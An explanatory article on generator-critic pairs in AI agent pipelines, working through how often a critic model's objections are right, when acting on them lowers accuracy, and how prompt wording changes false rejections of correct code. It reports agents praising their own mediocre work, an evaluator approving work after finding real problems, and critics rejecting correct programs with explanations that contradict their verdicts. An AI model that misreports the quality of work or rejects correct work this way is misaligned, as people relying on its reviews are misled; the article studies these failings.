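# Generator-critic pairs in AI agent pipelines: why a critic's objections are not automatically correct

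## What is a generator-critic pair, and why use one?

In a generator-critic pair, one AI agent, the generator, produces a piece of work, such as code, a mathematical proof, a web page or a written report. A second agent, the critic, examines the work and reports problems, and the generator then usually revises it. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, often with tools such as a code runner. Papers also call the critic a reviewer, evaluator, verifier or judge. An objection is a specific claim by the critic that something in the work is wrong or inadequate, and it can be mistaken because the critic is a language model too.

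The practical reason for adding a critic is that people can't read everything the generators write. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, collect some figures. Among 806 open-source projects that took up the coding agent Cursor, the volume of new code nearly quadrupled in the first month (up 281%), although the effect faded after the second. In telemetry from more than 10,000 developers, the time spent reviewing each proposed change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. A second model that reads every change before it goes in looks like an obvious economy. (Two of the three authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software does exactly this, so they have an interest in the question.)

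### The loop, step by step

The cycle starts with a task and a first draft. The critic reads both and writes a critique. A stopping rule then settles whether the draft is finished. If it isn't, the generator takes the critique, writes a revision, and the critic reads again. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, wrote this down as an algorithm in which a single model $M$ plays every part. With $x$ for the task, $y_t$ for the draft after $t$ revisions and $fb_t$ for the feedback on it:

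$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

The $p$'s are the instructions for each role, and $\|$ means joining texts end to end. The revising step gets all earlier drafts and feedback, which is meant to keep the model from repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in these experiments) or when the feedback contains a signal that no more work is needed. Under the second rule, the critic determines how long the loop runs, from a single round if it is easily satisfied to the full limit if it always finds a problem.

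A short example from the same paper: the model has to produce the sum of the numbers from 1 to N, and its draft is

```python
def sum(n):
    res = 0
    for i in range(n+1):
        res += i
    return res
```

The feedback was that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better. The revision replaced the loop with a single line, `return (n*(n+1))//2`. The task was to make the code faster, so the objection was relevant. If the task had asked only for a correct sum, the same comment would have been accurate but quite possibly not worth acting on. The revision also changed the output for some negative inputs, which the feedback never mentioned. For n = −5, the loop returns 0 and the formula returns 10. Probably nobody will call the function with a negative number, but acting on even a good objection can introduce a change that no one asked for.

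### Four outcomes, and a trap in the vocabulary

The draft either contains an error or it doesn't, and the critic either objects or lets it pass. Python's `range` stops one short of its argument, which makes the little function above a convenient place to see all four cases:

- The draft says `range(n)`, and the critic points out that the last number is missing. This is a real error reported.
- The draft says `range(n)`, and the critic passes it. This is a missed error.
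- The draft says `range(n+1)`, and the critic passes it. Correct work goes through.
- The draft says `range(n+1)`, and the critic claims that the loop runs one step too far. This is a false objection. If the generator complies, `sum(3)` returns 3 where it used to return 6, and the loop has made a harmful revision: correct work has become incorrect.

All four outcomes occur in measurements on current models. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each review the same 90 patches (proposed code changes) to Django, a Python web framework, at three effort settings, for a total of 810 reviews. Of the 495 reviews of wrong patches, 205 rejected the patch and 290 accepted it. Of the 315 reviews of correct patches, 27 rejected the patch and 288 accepted it. Pooled over models and settings, the detection rate (the share of real errors that the critic reports)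 was about 41%, and the false-objection rate (the share of correct items to which it objects) was about 9%.

Those errors were hard to catch, because every wrong patch in the sample passes the benchmark's ordinary tests. Most fail only a stricter set. Three pass even the stricter set, and the researchers counted them as wrong because the official fix handles some input that the patch does not. Some of the labels are also debatable. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not require what the failing test checks, so a critic that approved one of those 32 may have read the task correctly.

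A critic's verdicts and objections should be counted separately, because a critic can reject a faulty function for a reason that has nothing to do with the fault. The verdict is then right but the objection is false, and a generator that acts on it will change code that worked and leave the bug in place. To check for this, Shen and colleagues used language models to classify the 205 correct rejections, and found that most named the defect that the failing test checks.

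Researchers use the term "false positive" in opposite senses. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) and *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), "positive" means that the code meets its requirement, so a false positive is buggy code that the model accepted. In *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for code-review agents, "positive" means that the agent reported a bug, so a false positive is a spurious finding.

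| What happened | Shen and colleagues | Jin and Chen | Pereira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic rejects correct work (false objection) | false alarm | false negative | false positive |
| Critic passes faulty work (missed error) | false success | false positive | false negative |

The mix-up can reverse a conclusion. Jin and Chen report that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had a false-negative rate of 26.2% on a set of short Python problems when the prompt asked only for a yes or no. They mean that it rejected 26.2% of the correct solutions. It accepted only 2.4% of the buggy ones, and Jin and Chen call this lean towards fault-finding "over-correction". A reader who understood "false negative" as *CR-Bench* uses it would wrongly conclude that GPT-4o missed about a quarter of the bugs.

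### Where the pattern comes from

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used an early version of the critique-and-revise step to make a chatbot less harmful. They gave a model a prompt designed to draw out a harmful answer, told it to identify what was harmful in its reply, and then told it to rewrite the reply. In one example, the prompt asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, the critique calls this an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal, and the revision advises against it. They ran four rounds per prompt, each with one of 16 written principles drawn at random. The results were used to train a new model, so no user was relying on any single answer being right.

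Bai and colleagues also read samples from their largest model and found that the critiques "often made inaccurate or overstated criticisms". The revisions were generally more harmless anyway. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, large models did about as well, as scored by a separate model the researchers had trained on human judgments of harmlessness. Most of the improvement apparently came from the instruction to remove harmful content. An improved second draft is therefore weak evidence that the criticism was correct. The same revisions that raised harmlessness scores also lowered helpfulness scores.

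*Self-Refine* turned critique and revision into a general method for improving an answer before anyone sees it. Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single draft. The gains were very uneven. GPT-4's preference score on dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its score on maths problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. The maths gain was small because the models couldn't tell whether there was an error to fix. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model only that its current answer was wrong, the gain rose above 5 points.

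They then read 35 cases by hand in which the loop had failed to improve a maths answer or a program. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. Only 6% came from a reviser that mishandled good feedback. Thirty-five cases is not many, and the models are more than three years old, but this is early evidence that the weak point of the loop is the critique. (The reviser sometimes made up for it. In a third of the successes they read, the feedback was partly wrong too.)

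Some of the reported benefit came from giving the model fuller instructions. In one of the seven tasks, writing a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, ChatGPT's score rose from 44 to 67 with self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, pointed out that the feedback prompt explained the requirements more fully than the original prompt had. When they put those requirements in the first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8, and adding the self-correction loop lowered the score to 75.1. A fair test of a critic must give the same instructions to the generator working alone, which many informal before-and-after comparisons don't do.

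### How far the comparison with GANs holds

Developers often liken the pair to a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to train a model that produces realistic data such as images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples. A discriminator $D$ looks at a sample $x$ and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The two train against each other on

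$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term rewards $D$ for identifying real examples and the second for identifying fakes. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs describes this as ordinary supervised learning with two classes, real and fake.

A prompted critic has no counterpart to the first term in the formula, which penalises $D$ for rejecting real examples. Without that term, $D$ would do best by outputting 0 for every sample, rejecting them all. A language model prompted to find problems is in a somewhat better position because it has seen a great deal of good code in training. But nothing in the loop penalises it for objecting to work known to be correct, so the loop will run even if the critic's standard is too high or too low.

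The other difference is that GAN training keeps updating $D$'s weights in response to its mistakes. In an agent pipeline, the weights usually stay fixed, and the generator and critic exchange only text. A critic that misreads `range(n+1)` once is therefore liable to misread it again unless somebody changes its instructions.

### The case for a separate critic

The best argument for splitting the two roles comes from practice. In March 2026 Anthropic published one developer's account of building a harness (the software that runs models and passes work between them) to produce web designs and whole applications without human help. The developer borrowed the two-role design from GANs because agents that had to grade their own output tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem was worst in design, where no test can settle whether the work is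 good, but agents also judged their work poorly on tasks with checkable results.

Giving the grading to a separate agent did not by itself fix this leniency, because that agent was also a language model and tended to favour model-written work. But the developer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own output. The evaluator's criticism also gave the generator something specific to respond to.

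For applications, the harness had three agents. A planner expanded a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then built the product one feature at a time, in stages the developer calls sprints. An evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a web browser, to click through the running application as a user would. It also checked the database. These tests gave it evidence it could not have gotten from reading the code. The evaluator graded each sprint on several criteria, and if any score fell below the threshold, it sent the work back with an explanation.

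Before writing any code for a sprint, the generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on a contract. One sprint's contract had 27 criteria for a level editor alone. An objection can then be checked against the agreed criteria. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that graders judge inconsistently when their rubrics are vague, and that a model used as a grader needs to be calibrated against people.

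The evaluator did its job poorly at first. In early runs it would identify a real problem, decide it was minor, and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed bugs in less obvious places. Over several rounds, the developer read its logs, found where its judgment differed from their own, and rewrote its instructions. In effect, the developer was manually providing the reference standard that real data provides in a GAN. The evaluator ended up closer to one person's standards, but it still missed some bugs in deeply nested features.

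Using Claude Opus 4.5, the developer asked a single agent and the full harness to build a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's version looked plausible, but its game didn't respond to input. The harness's version had a game that a person could play, at more than 20 times the cost. This is one developer's report on a company's own models, not a controlled trial. The harness also had a planner and a far more ambitious specification, so the evaluator wasn't the only difference. In the design experiments, the first draft beat an unprompted baseline before the evaluator had given any feedback. This suggests that the grading criteria in the generator's prompt accounted for part of the gain, which is the same problem Huang and colleagues raised.

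The evaluator's individual findings are better evidence, because anyone can check them against the specification. On a later build, a music production program made with Opus 4.6, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button toggled but didn't capture sound. The specification explicitly called for features of this kind, but the generator had left them as stubs.

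By then, though, the generator needed the evaluator for less of its work. With Opus 4.5, the builds were at the edge of what the generator could do alone, and the evaluator caught significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 handled more of the same work reliably. The developer dropped the sprints, ran the evaluator only at the end, and concluded that it had become "unnecessary overhead" for tasks well within the generator's ability but still helped with the parts at the edge. On this view, whether to use a critic depends on the task and the current model, and should be reconsidered with each release. The developer measured the overhead in time and money (the music program took about four hours and $124) and gives no figure for how often the evaluator objected to something that worked.

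## How likely is an objection to be right?

If the generator is good, most of a critic's objections will be false even when the critic catches 80% of errors and objects to only 20% of correct items. Correct items outnumber errors by so much that 20% of the correct items is more than 80% of the errors.

### Precision depends on the generator too

Let $a$ be the generator's accuracy, meaning the share of items that are correct before any review. Let $h$ be the critic's detection rate and $f$ its false-objection rate. A share $1-a$ of the items is wrong, and the critic objects to a fraction $h$ of those. A share $a$ is correct, and the critic objects to a fraction $f$ of those. Precision, the share of objections that are right, is therefore

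$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-a)h}{(1-a)h + af}$$

If a report makes 100 factual claims and 90 are correct, a critic with $h = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$ objects to 8 of the 10 wrong claims and 18 of the 90 correct ones. Only 8 of its 26 objections are right, a precision of 31%. If only 60 of the 100 claims are correct, a critic with the same $h$ and $f$ makes 32 right objections and 12 wrong ones, and its precision is 73%.

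The same relation is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{right objections}}{\text{false objections}} = \frac{1-a}{a} \times \frac{h}{f}$$

An objection multiplies the odds that a claim is wrong by $h/f$. Here that ratio is 4, so an objection raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9. For an objection to be more likely right than wrong, the ratio must exceed 9 when 90% of claims are correct, and 19 when 95% are.

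A critic that catches most errors is still no better than chance if it objects to correct answers just as often. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that sampled a model's answer eight times and flagged it if the samples disagreed. On formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), it flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's values, including 94% of the correct ones. Of the values it flagged, 28% were wrong, about the same share as if it had flagged values at random.

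A critic's precision on a benchmark can be much higher than in ordinary use, because many benchmarks contain a far larger share of faulty items. Jin and Chen gave each model equal numbers of correct and buggy programs. On HumanEval, with the fullest of their three prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a 2025 model) rejected 36.0% of the correct programs and accepted 0.61% of the buggy ones, so $f = 0.36$ and $h = 0.994$. The Claude 5.5 models that reviewed Django patches in November 2026 had pooled rates of about $h = 0.41$ and $f = 0.09$. The precisions below are calculations from those rates, not measurements:

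| Share of items that are faulty | Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | Claude 5.5 models, Django |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 83% |
| 10% | 23% | 35% |
| 5% | 13% | 20% |

If only 5% of programs had bugs, about seven in eight of Sonnet 4.5's objections would be false, even though it misses almost no bugs. The Claude 5.5 models missed more than half of the faulty patches, but their objections deserve more weight because their $h/f$ is 4.8, compared with 2.8 for Sonnet 4.5. The tasks are too different to show whether the newer models are better critics. In the Django sample, 88% of the rejections were right, but 61% of the reviews were of wrong patches. A team whose agents get 19 in 20 patches right can expect a much lower share of correct rejections.

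### When acting on objections makes the work worse

Low precision does no harm to the work if the generator ignores the false objections, and high precision does no good if it can't fix what the critic finds. So the calculation needs two more rates. Let $r$ be the probability that a right objection leads to a repair, and $b$ the probability that a false one leads to a harmful revision. The change in accuracy is

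$$\Delta = (1-a)hr - afb$$

Suppose 75% of right objections lead to a repair ($r = 0.75$) and 50% of false ones damage a correct claim ($b = 0.5$). In the report with 90 correct claims, the 8 right objections lead to 6 repairs and the 18 false ones damage 9 correct claims, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. In the report with 60 correct claims, the 32 right objections lead to 24 repairs and the 12 false ones damage 6 correct claims, so accuracy rises from 60% to 78%.

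Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the accuracy at which the loop neither helps nor harms:

$$a^* = \frac{hr}{hr + fb} = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.1} \approx 86\%$$

This critic helps when the generator's accuracy is below 86% and does harm above that, because a better generator leaves fewer errors to repair and more correct items to damage. Equivalently, revision helps only if the critic's precision exceeds $b/(r+b)$, which is 40% with these numbers. The critic's precision is well above that threshold on the worse report, at 73%, but below it on the better one, at 31%.

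Something very similar happened to GPT-4 Turbo. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked eleven models each question twice and estimated how often each model kept a right answer and how often it fixed a wrong one. There was no separate critic, but the same calculation applies. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 8.3% for Llama3-8B. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama3-8B's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

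By the break-even formula, GPT-4 Turbo, which fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers, had a break-even accuracy of about 88%, and it started above that. Llama3-8B fixed 44.9% and started well below its break-even accuracy of about 84%. A model with GPT-4 Turbo's rates that started at 71% accuracy would have gained almost 5 percentage points.

The more accurate the generator, the more repairs a loop must make for each unit of damage, and this requirement rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates that to break even, the repair rate $hr$ must be 3 times the damage rate $fb$ at 75% accuracy and 19 times at 95%. A loop that damages more than one in 19 correct items will therefore lower the accuracy of a 95%-accurate generator's output even if it repairs every error.

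### A more selective critic

Suppose the critic objects only when it has a stronger case, so that $h$ drops to 0.6 and $f$ to 0.02. On the report with 90 correct claims, it makes 6 right objections and, on average, 1.8 false ones, for a precision of 77%. With the same $r$ and $b$, the loop repairs 4.5 claims and damages 0.9, so accuracy rises to 93.6%. The break-even accuracy rises from 86% to about 98%.

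This critic misses two more errors than the eager one but raises about 16 fewer false objections. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones nine to one, so a one-percentage-point drop in the false-objection rate affects nine times as many claims as the same drop in the detection rate.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same trade-off in two open-weight models answering yes/no questions about a passage. When asked to reconsider, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers but changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected only 20.7% of its wrong answers but spoiled just 1.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy rose by 1.7 points. Their initial accuracies were similar (89% and 86%), so most of the difference comes from how often they left correct answers alone.

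Prompting a critic to look for errors can lower accuracy. When Yang and colleagues used a prompt that encouraged Llama3-8B to find errors in its GSM8K answers, the share of wrong answers it fixed rose by 3 points, and the share of right answers it made wrong rose by 14. Starting from 71.0%, those rates imply a final accuracy of about 69%, whereas repeating the question had raised it to 78.1%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered both rates. Yang and colleagues found it hard to get the model to fix more wrong answers while spoiling fewer right ones without further training.

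Higher precision alone doesn't show that a critic has improved, either. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that a review pipeline can raise its precision by discarding doubtful objections, and that the precision figure doesn't show how many of those were right. Anyone reporting the 77% in the example should add that the critic now misses 4 errors in 10 instead of 2.

### The same formula in the literature

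Several groups have derived this accounting, mostly for models that revise their own answers:

| Source | Share of errors repaired | Share of correct items damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Formula above | $hr$ | $fb$ |
| Yang and colleagues | $CS$ | $1 - CL$ |
| Zhang | RecoveryRate | HarmRate |
| Reitich | $c$ | $\gamma$ |
| Polat and colleagues | $r_d r_p$ | $\phi\rho$ |

The "confidence level" $CL$ is the chance of keeping a right answer, and the "critique score" $CS$ is the chance of fixing a wrong one. Liu and Meng independently arrived at the same break-even rule in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, as Reitich acknowledges.

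The formulas with only two rates need only the answers before and after revision, but they can't distinguish a critic that missed an error from a generator that botched the repair. That requires all four rates, which Polat and colleagues use, as do Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) in *The Calibration Floor*. The distinction matters when deciding what to improve. In the chemistry experiments, a verifier looked up each claim in a database and gave the model the correct value whenever it found a mismatch. Repair then succeeded 80–97% of the time, but the detection rate ranged from 19% to 94% depending on the kind of claim, so there was more to gain from improving detection.

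When the models in that study worked on molecular formulas, they began with a 22% error rate. The verifier caught 82% of the errors, and 97% of the repairs to those errors worked. Ignoring damage, the formula for the final error rate predicts 4.5%, close to the observed 4%.

If the rates stay constant, the same calculation also covers repeated rounds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the accuracy after $t$ rounds, which in the notation above is

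$$a_t = a^* + (1 - hr - fb)^t\,(a_0 - a^*)$$

With the eager critic, the bracket $1 - hr - fb$ is 0.3, so each round removes 70% of the remaining distance to $a^*$. A generator that starts at 60% accuracy rises to 78%, then 83%, then 85%. One that starts at 90% falls to 87%, then 86%. Both converge on the break-even accuracy, and more rounds can't move either past it. Yang and colleagues call this limit an upper bound, but it is one only for a generator that starts below it. In five-round tests on eight models, none newer than 2024, the predicted curves fitted the results well, and a model's starting accuracy didn't affect where it ended up.

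### What missed errors and false objections cost

So far, we have counted one repair as equal to one damaged item. Zhang allows for other preferences by subtracting $\lambda$ times the damage, plus a penalty for the extra computation. A $\lambda$ above 1 makes sense if, for instance, people already rely on the parts that work. For the generator at 60%, 24 repairs outweigh 6 damaged claims as long as $\lambda$ is below 4. The limit is much higher for some systems. The method in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) repaired 152 wrong answers and damaged 5 correct ones, so its repairs would outweigh the damage up to a $\lambda$ of about 30.

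If the generator acts on every objection, the critic should not object as much as possible just because a missed error would be very harmful. Revision can turn correct claims into errors, and those reach the reader too. When 90 of 100 claims are correct at the start, the eager critic leaves 13 errors in the report, compared with 6.4 for the selective one.

The argument does work if someone checks each objection first. Suppose the checker is always right, so that false objections cost time but do no damage:

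| | Eager critic ($h=0.8$, $f=0.2$) | Selective critic ($h=0.6$, $f=0.02$) |
|---|---|---|
| Objections per 100 claims | 26 | 7.8 |
| Precision | 31% | 77% |
| Accuracy if the generator acts on all of them | 87% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy if it acts only on the right ones | 96% | 94.5% |

With the check in place, the eager critic comes out ahead. The price is about 18 more checks for 1.5 more repairs, or 12 checks per extra repair. If a check takes 15 minutes, that is three hours, which is cheap for a security hole and absurd for a typo. In general, an objection is worth checking if

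$$\text{precision} \times r \times L > k$$

where $L$ is the loss that a repair would prevent and $k$ is the cost of the check. At the 13% precision calculated for Sonnet 4.5, someone would have to check about eight objections to find one real bug.

In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) used a critic in this way to label data. One model labelled images and texts, another estimated the chance that each label was wrong, and people reviewed the most suspicious labels up to a fixed budget. A false objection used up part of the budget but left the correct label unchanged. On most datasets, models trained on these labels performed within 2% of models trained on fully human labels, and the method saved up to 90% of the human effort. The savings depend on the critic ranking the real errors near the top. The labelling and criticising models dated from 2024 and early 2025.

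### What breaks the formula

Comparing the 60% and 90% generators this way assumes that the critic's rates are the same for both. That probably overstates the critic's performance at 90%, because a stronger generator makes fewer easy mistakes, and those that remain are harder to notice and fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model, both weaker, corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. The DeepSeek figure may be the least reliable, since a model with 94% accuracy makes few errors to count. If $h$ and $r$ fall as the generator improves, the break-even accuracy is lower than older measurements suggest, unless the damage rate also falls.

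The rates also depend on which models are paired. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama then got wrong 27% of the problems it had previously got right, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, only 6% of its right answers turned wrong, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates depend on the mix of tasks as well. When Reitich changed the proportions of easy and hard problems, predictions from a single set of rates were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 for predictions that used separate rates for each difficulty level.

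The items in one piece of work are also usually not independent. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of false objections, but it can put any single batch far from the average. Polat and colleagues describe a simple verifier that flagged 116 values for the band gap, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity. Of these, 107 were correct experimental values that the verifier had compared with a database of computed values, which run lower, so one wrong standard produced 107 false objections. In code, revising one function may also break another that nobody objected to, and neither term of the formula includes that damage.

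The rates are also hard to measure because test programs usually count an answer as wrong if they can't read it. If the first answer is unreadable and the second is readable and correct, the test records a repair even if the model's underlying answer never changed. Chen and colleagues separated these cases in a small test of two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but the net gain was zero among answers that were readable both times.

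Total accuracy before and after revision doesn't show the rates either. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on 200 maths problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. As Reitich points out, the model may have corrected none of its nine errors and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right answers wrong. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of each answer before and after the review.

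## Why do critics reject correct work?

A critic's false-objection rate can change greatly when only its instructions change. In 2026, Jin and Chen gave five models the same programs with three different prompts. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct programs with the shortest prompt and nearly three quarters with the longest.

### The same programs under three prompts

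The experiment used more than 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming exercises, and QuixBugs, a small set of algorithms with known defects. The models saw the task description and one program, with no tests and no way to run the code. The shortest prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the code met the requirement. A longer one asked for the verdict and then a brief explanation. The longest asked for the verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

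The middle three columns show the share of correct HumanEval programs that each model rejected:

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix | Buggy programs accepted (shortest → longest prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% |
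| Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 correct programs instead of 43, but it also caught the 4 buggy programs it had previously accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected about 16 more correct programs and caught 3 more buggy ones, a smaller increase in false rejections per additional bug caught.

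GPT-4o's objections are therefore much less reliable under the longest prompt. The ratio of its detection rate to its false-objection rate falls from 3.7 to 1.4. If 90% of the programs were correct, 29% of its objections would be right with the shortest prompt and 13% with the longest. On MBPP, it rejected 87.9% of the correct programs under the longest prompt, so an objection there is almost no evidence that a program is wrong.

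Asking for an explanation didn't always make a model stricter. When Mistral Small 3.1 had to explain its verdict, it rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks. On MBPP, it rejected 47.8% of them instead of 60.9%. But on HumanEval it also accepted 14.6% of buggy programs instead of 6.7%, so on that benchmark it had mostly become more lenient.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate rose only slightly, and the rise may be noise. When Jin and Chen later tested a filter that runs the code, they reported new starting figures for the longest prompt, apparently from a separate run. In that run, Gemini's false-objection rate on HumanEval was 25.0%, no higher than its rate with the shortest prompt, and Claude's was 46.0% instead of the 36.0% reported earlier. A ten-point gap between two of these measurements may therefore be noise, but GPT-4o's rise is much larger. For every model except Gemini, both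 sets of figures show more false rejections with the longest prompt than with the shortest on all three benchmarks.

A smaller experiment had already shown this pattern. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on correct programs only. GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval programs when it only had to give a verdict, 78.0% when it also had to explain, and 89.0% when it also had to offer a fix. The direction matches the 2026 results, but the rates are far higher, even though the model's name and the benchmark are the same. The cause of the gap is unclear, but small differences in wording or an update to the model could each produce it, which is a good reason not to apply a published rate to another pipeline.

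Some of the "false" rejections may also be reasonable. As Jin and Chen acknowledge, a benchmark's official solution can reflect just one of several valid readings of the task. If a task asks for the numbers "between 3 and 7" and the official program includes 7, a critic could reasonably reject it. Such ambiguity probably can't explain most of the rise in GPT-4o's false rejections, because the programs and their labels were the same under every prompt, but it could explain part of it if the longer prompts made the model look harder for other readings.

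### What the critics claimed was wrong

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason in the explanation. Four reasons account for 87% of them. The examples in this table are invented, and all concern the earlier function that adds the numbers from 1 to N:

| Reason | Share | What such an objection might say |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "The loop does not accumulate the total correctly", with no input that fails |
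| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The function must raise an error for negative numbers" |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | "`range(n+1)` runs one step too far" |
| Misread specification | 11.7% | "The function should return a list of running totals" |

The critics mostly claimed that working code would produce wrong results, and nearly half the time they made this claim in general terms. They rarely complained about style or speed. The most common reason for rejection, for all five models, was "logic error", a category that covers any broad claim that the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often without a case that would prove it.

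These categories describe what the model objected to, not why, and its explanations are poor evidence of its reasons. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation matched its verdict, without judging the code. GPT-4o found 61 contradictions in its own reviews, and in 93% of them it had rejected code that its explanation described as correct. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, it had accepted the program and then described a defect.

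These contradictions may arise because each prompt asked for the verdict first. A model that followed the instructions gave its verdict before it had written any analysis. If it then worked through the code and found nothing wrong, it had already answered "no". Only a minority of reviews were contradictory, though. Under the longest prompt on MBPP, 89 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's roughly 1,000 explanations contradicted the verdict or were too vague to support it.

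Correct rejections often came with the wrong diagnosis. When a model rightly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation matched the recorded type of bug 65.0% of the time for Claude, 59.1% for GPT-4o and 44.2% for Llama. The explanations nearly always matched the recorded symptom, but this is a weak test because one of the few symptom categories, "incorrect output", fits almost any complaint about a program.

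The bug-type test may be too strict. One program counts the digits of a number with a loop that should run until the number reaches 0, but a bug makes it run until the number reaches 12. The model's explanation identifies the faulty condition and the correct stopping value, so a programmer who read it would fix the right line. The test still counts the diagnosis as wrong, because the explanation calls the problem "missing logic" and the benchmark labels it a wrong value.

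But the same explanation wrongly claims that the loop also stops too early for the input 11223305. If the loop removes the last digit on each pass, as functions like this usually do, that number never passes through 12, and the program never stops. So one review can contain a correct verdict, a useful diagnosis and a false statement about what the code does.

### Does a request for faults create them?

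The question "What is wrong with this function?" implies that something is wrong, so a model trained to follow instructions may supply a fault. The longest prompt in the experiment was less leading because the model first had to say whether the code was right. But two of the prompt's three steps covered what to do after a "no", and a "yes" required nothing further.

This account explains the results only in part. Most of GPT-4o's rise on HumanEval, from 26.2% to 58.5%, came from the prompt that added a request for an explanation but not for a fix. That prompt was neutral, asking why the code meets or does not meet the requirement, so something other than a presupposed fault must have contributed.

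The length of the answer doesn't fully explain the rejections either. In 2025, Jin and Chen tested two prompts that asked for a long analysis before the verdict but no fix. The first had the model list each requirement, mark whether the code met it, and then decide. The second had it describe what the program should do and what the code actually does, then compare the two. With the second prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval programs, compared with 52.4% when it gave only a verdict and 11.0% when it also had to explain and offer a fix.

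Across three models and three benchmarks, the two new prompts did better than the verdict-only prompt in 14 of 18 comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. The worst result was on MBPP, where GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs fell from 63.7% with the verdict-only prompt to 48.3% with the list of demands.

The new prompts both removed the fix and moved the verdict to the end, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. The experiment also included no buggy programs, so a prompt that only made the models more lenient would have looked just as good. The comparison prompt is worth trying, but anyone who adopts it should check that it still catches real errors.

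### Quotas and repeated checks

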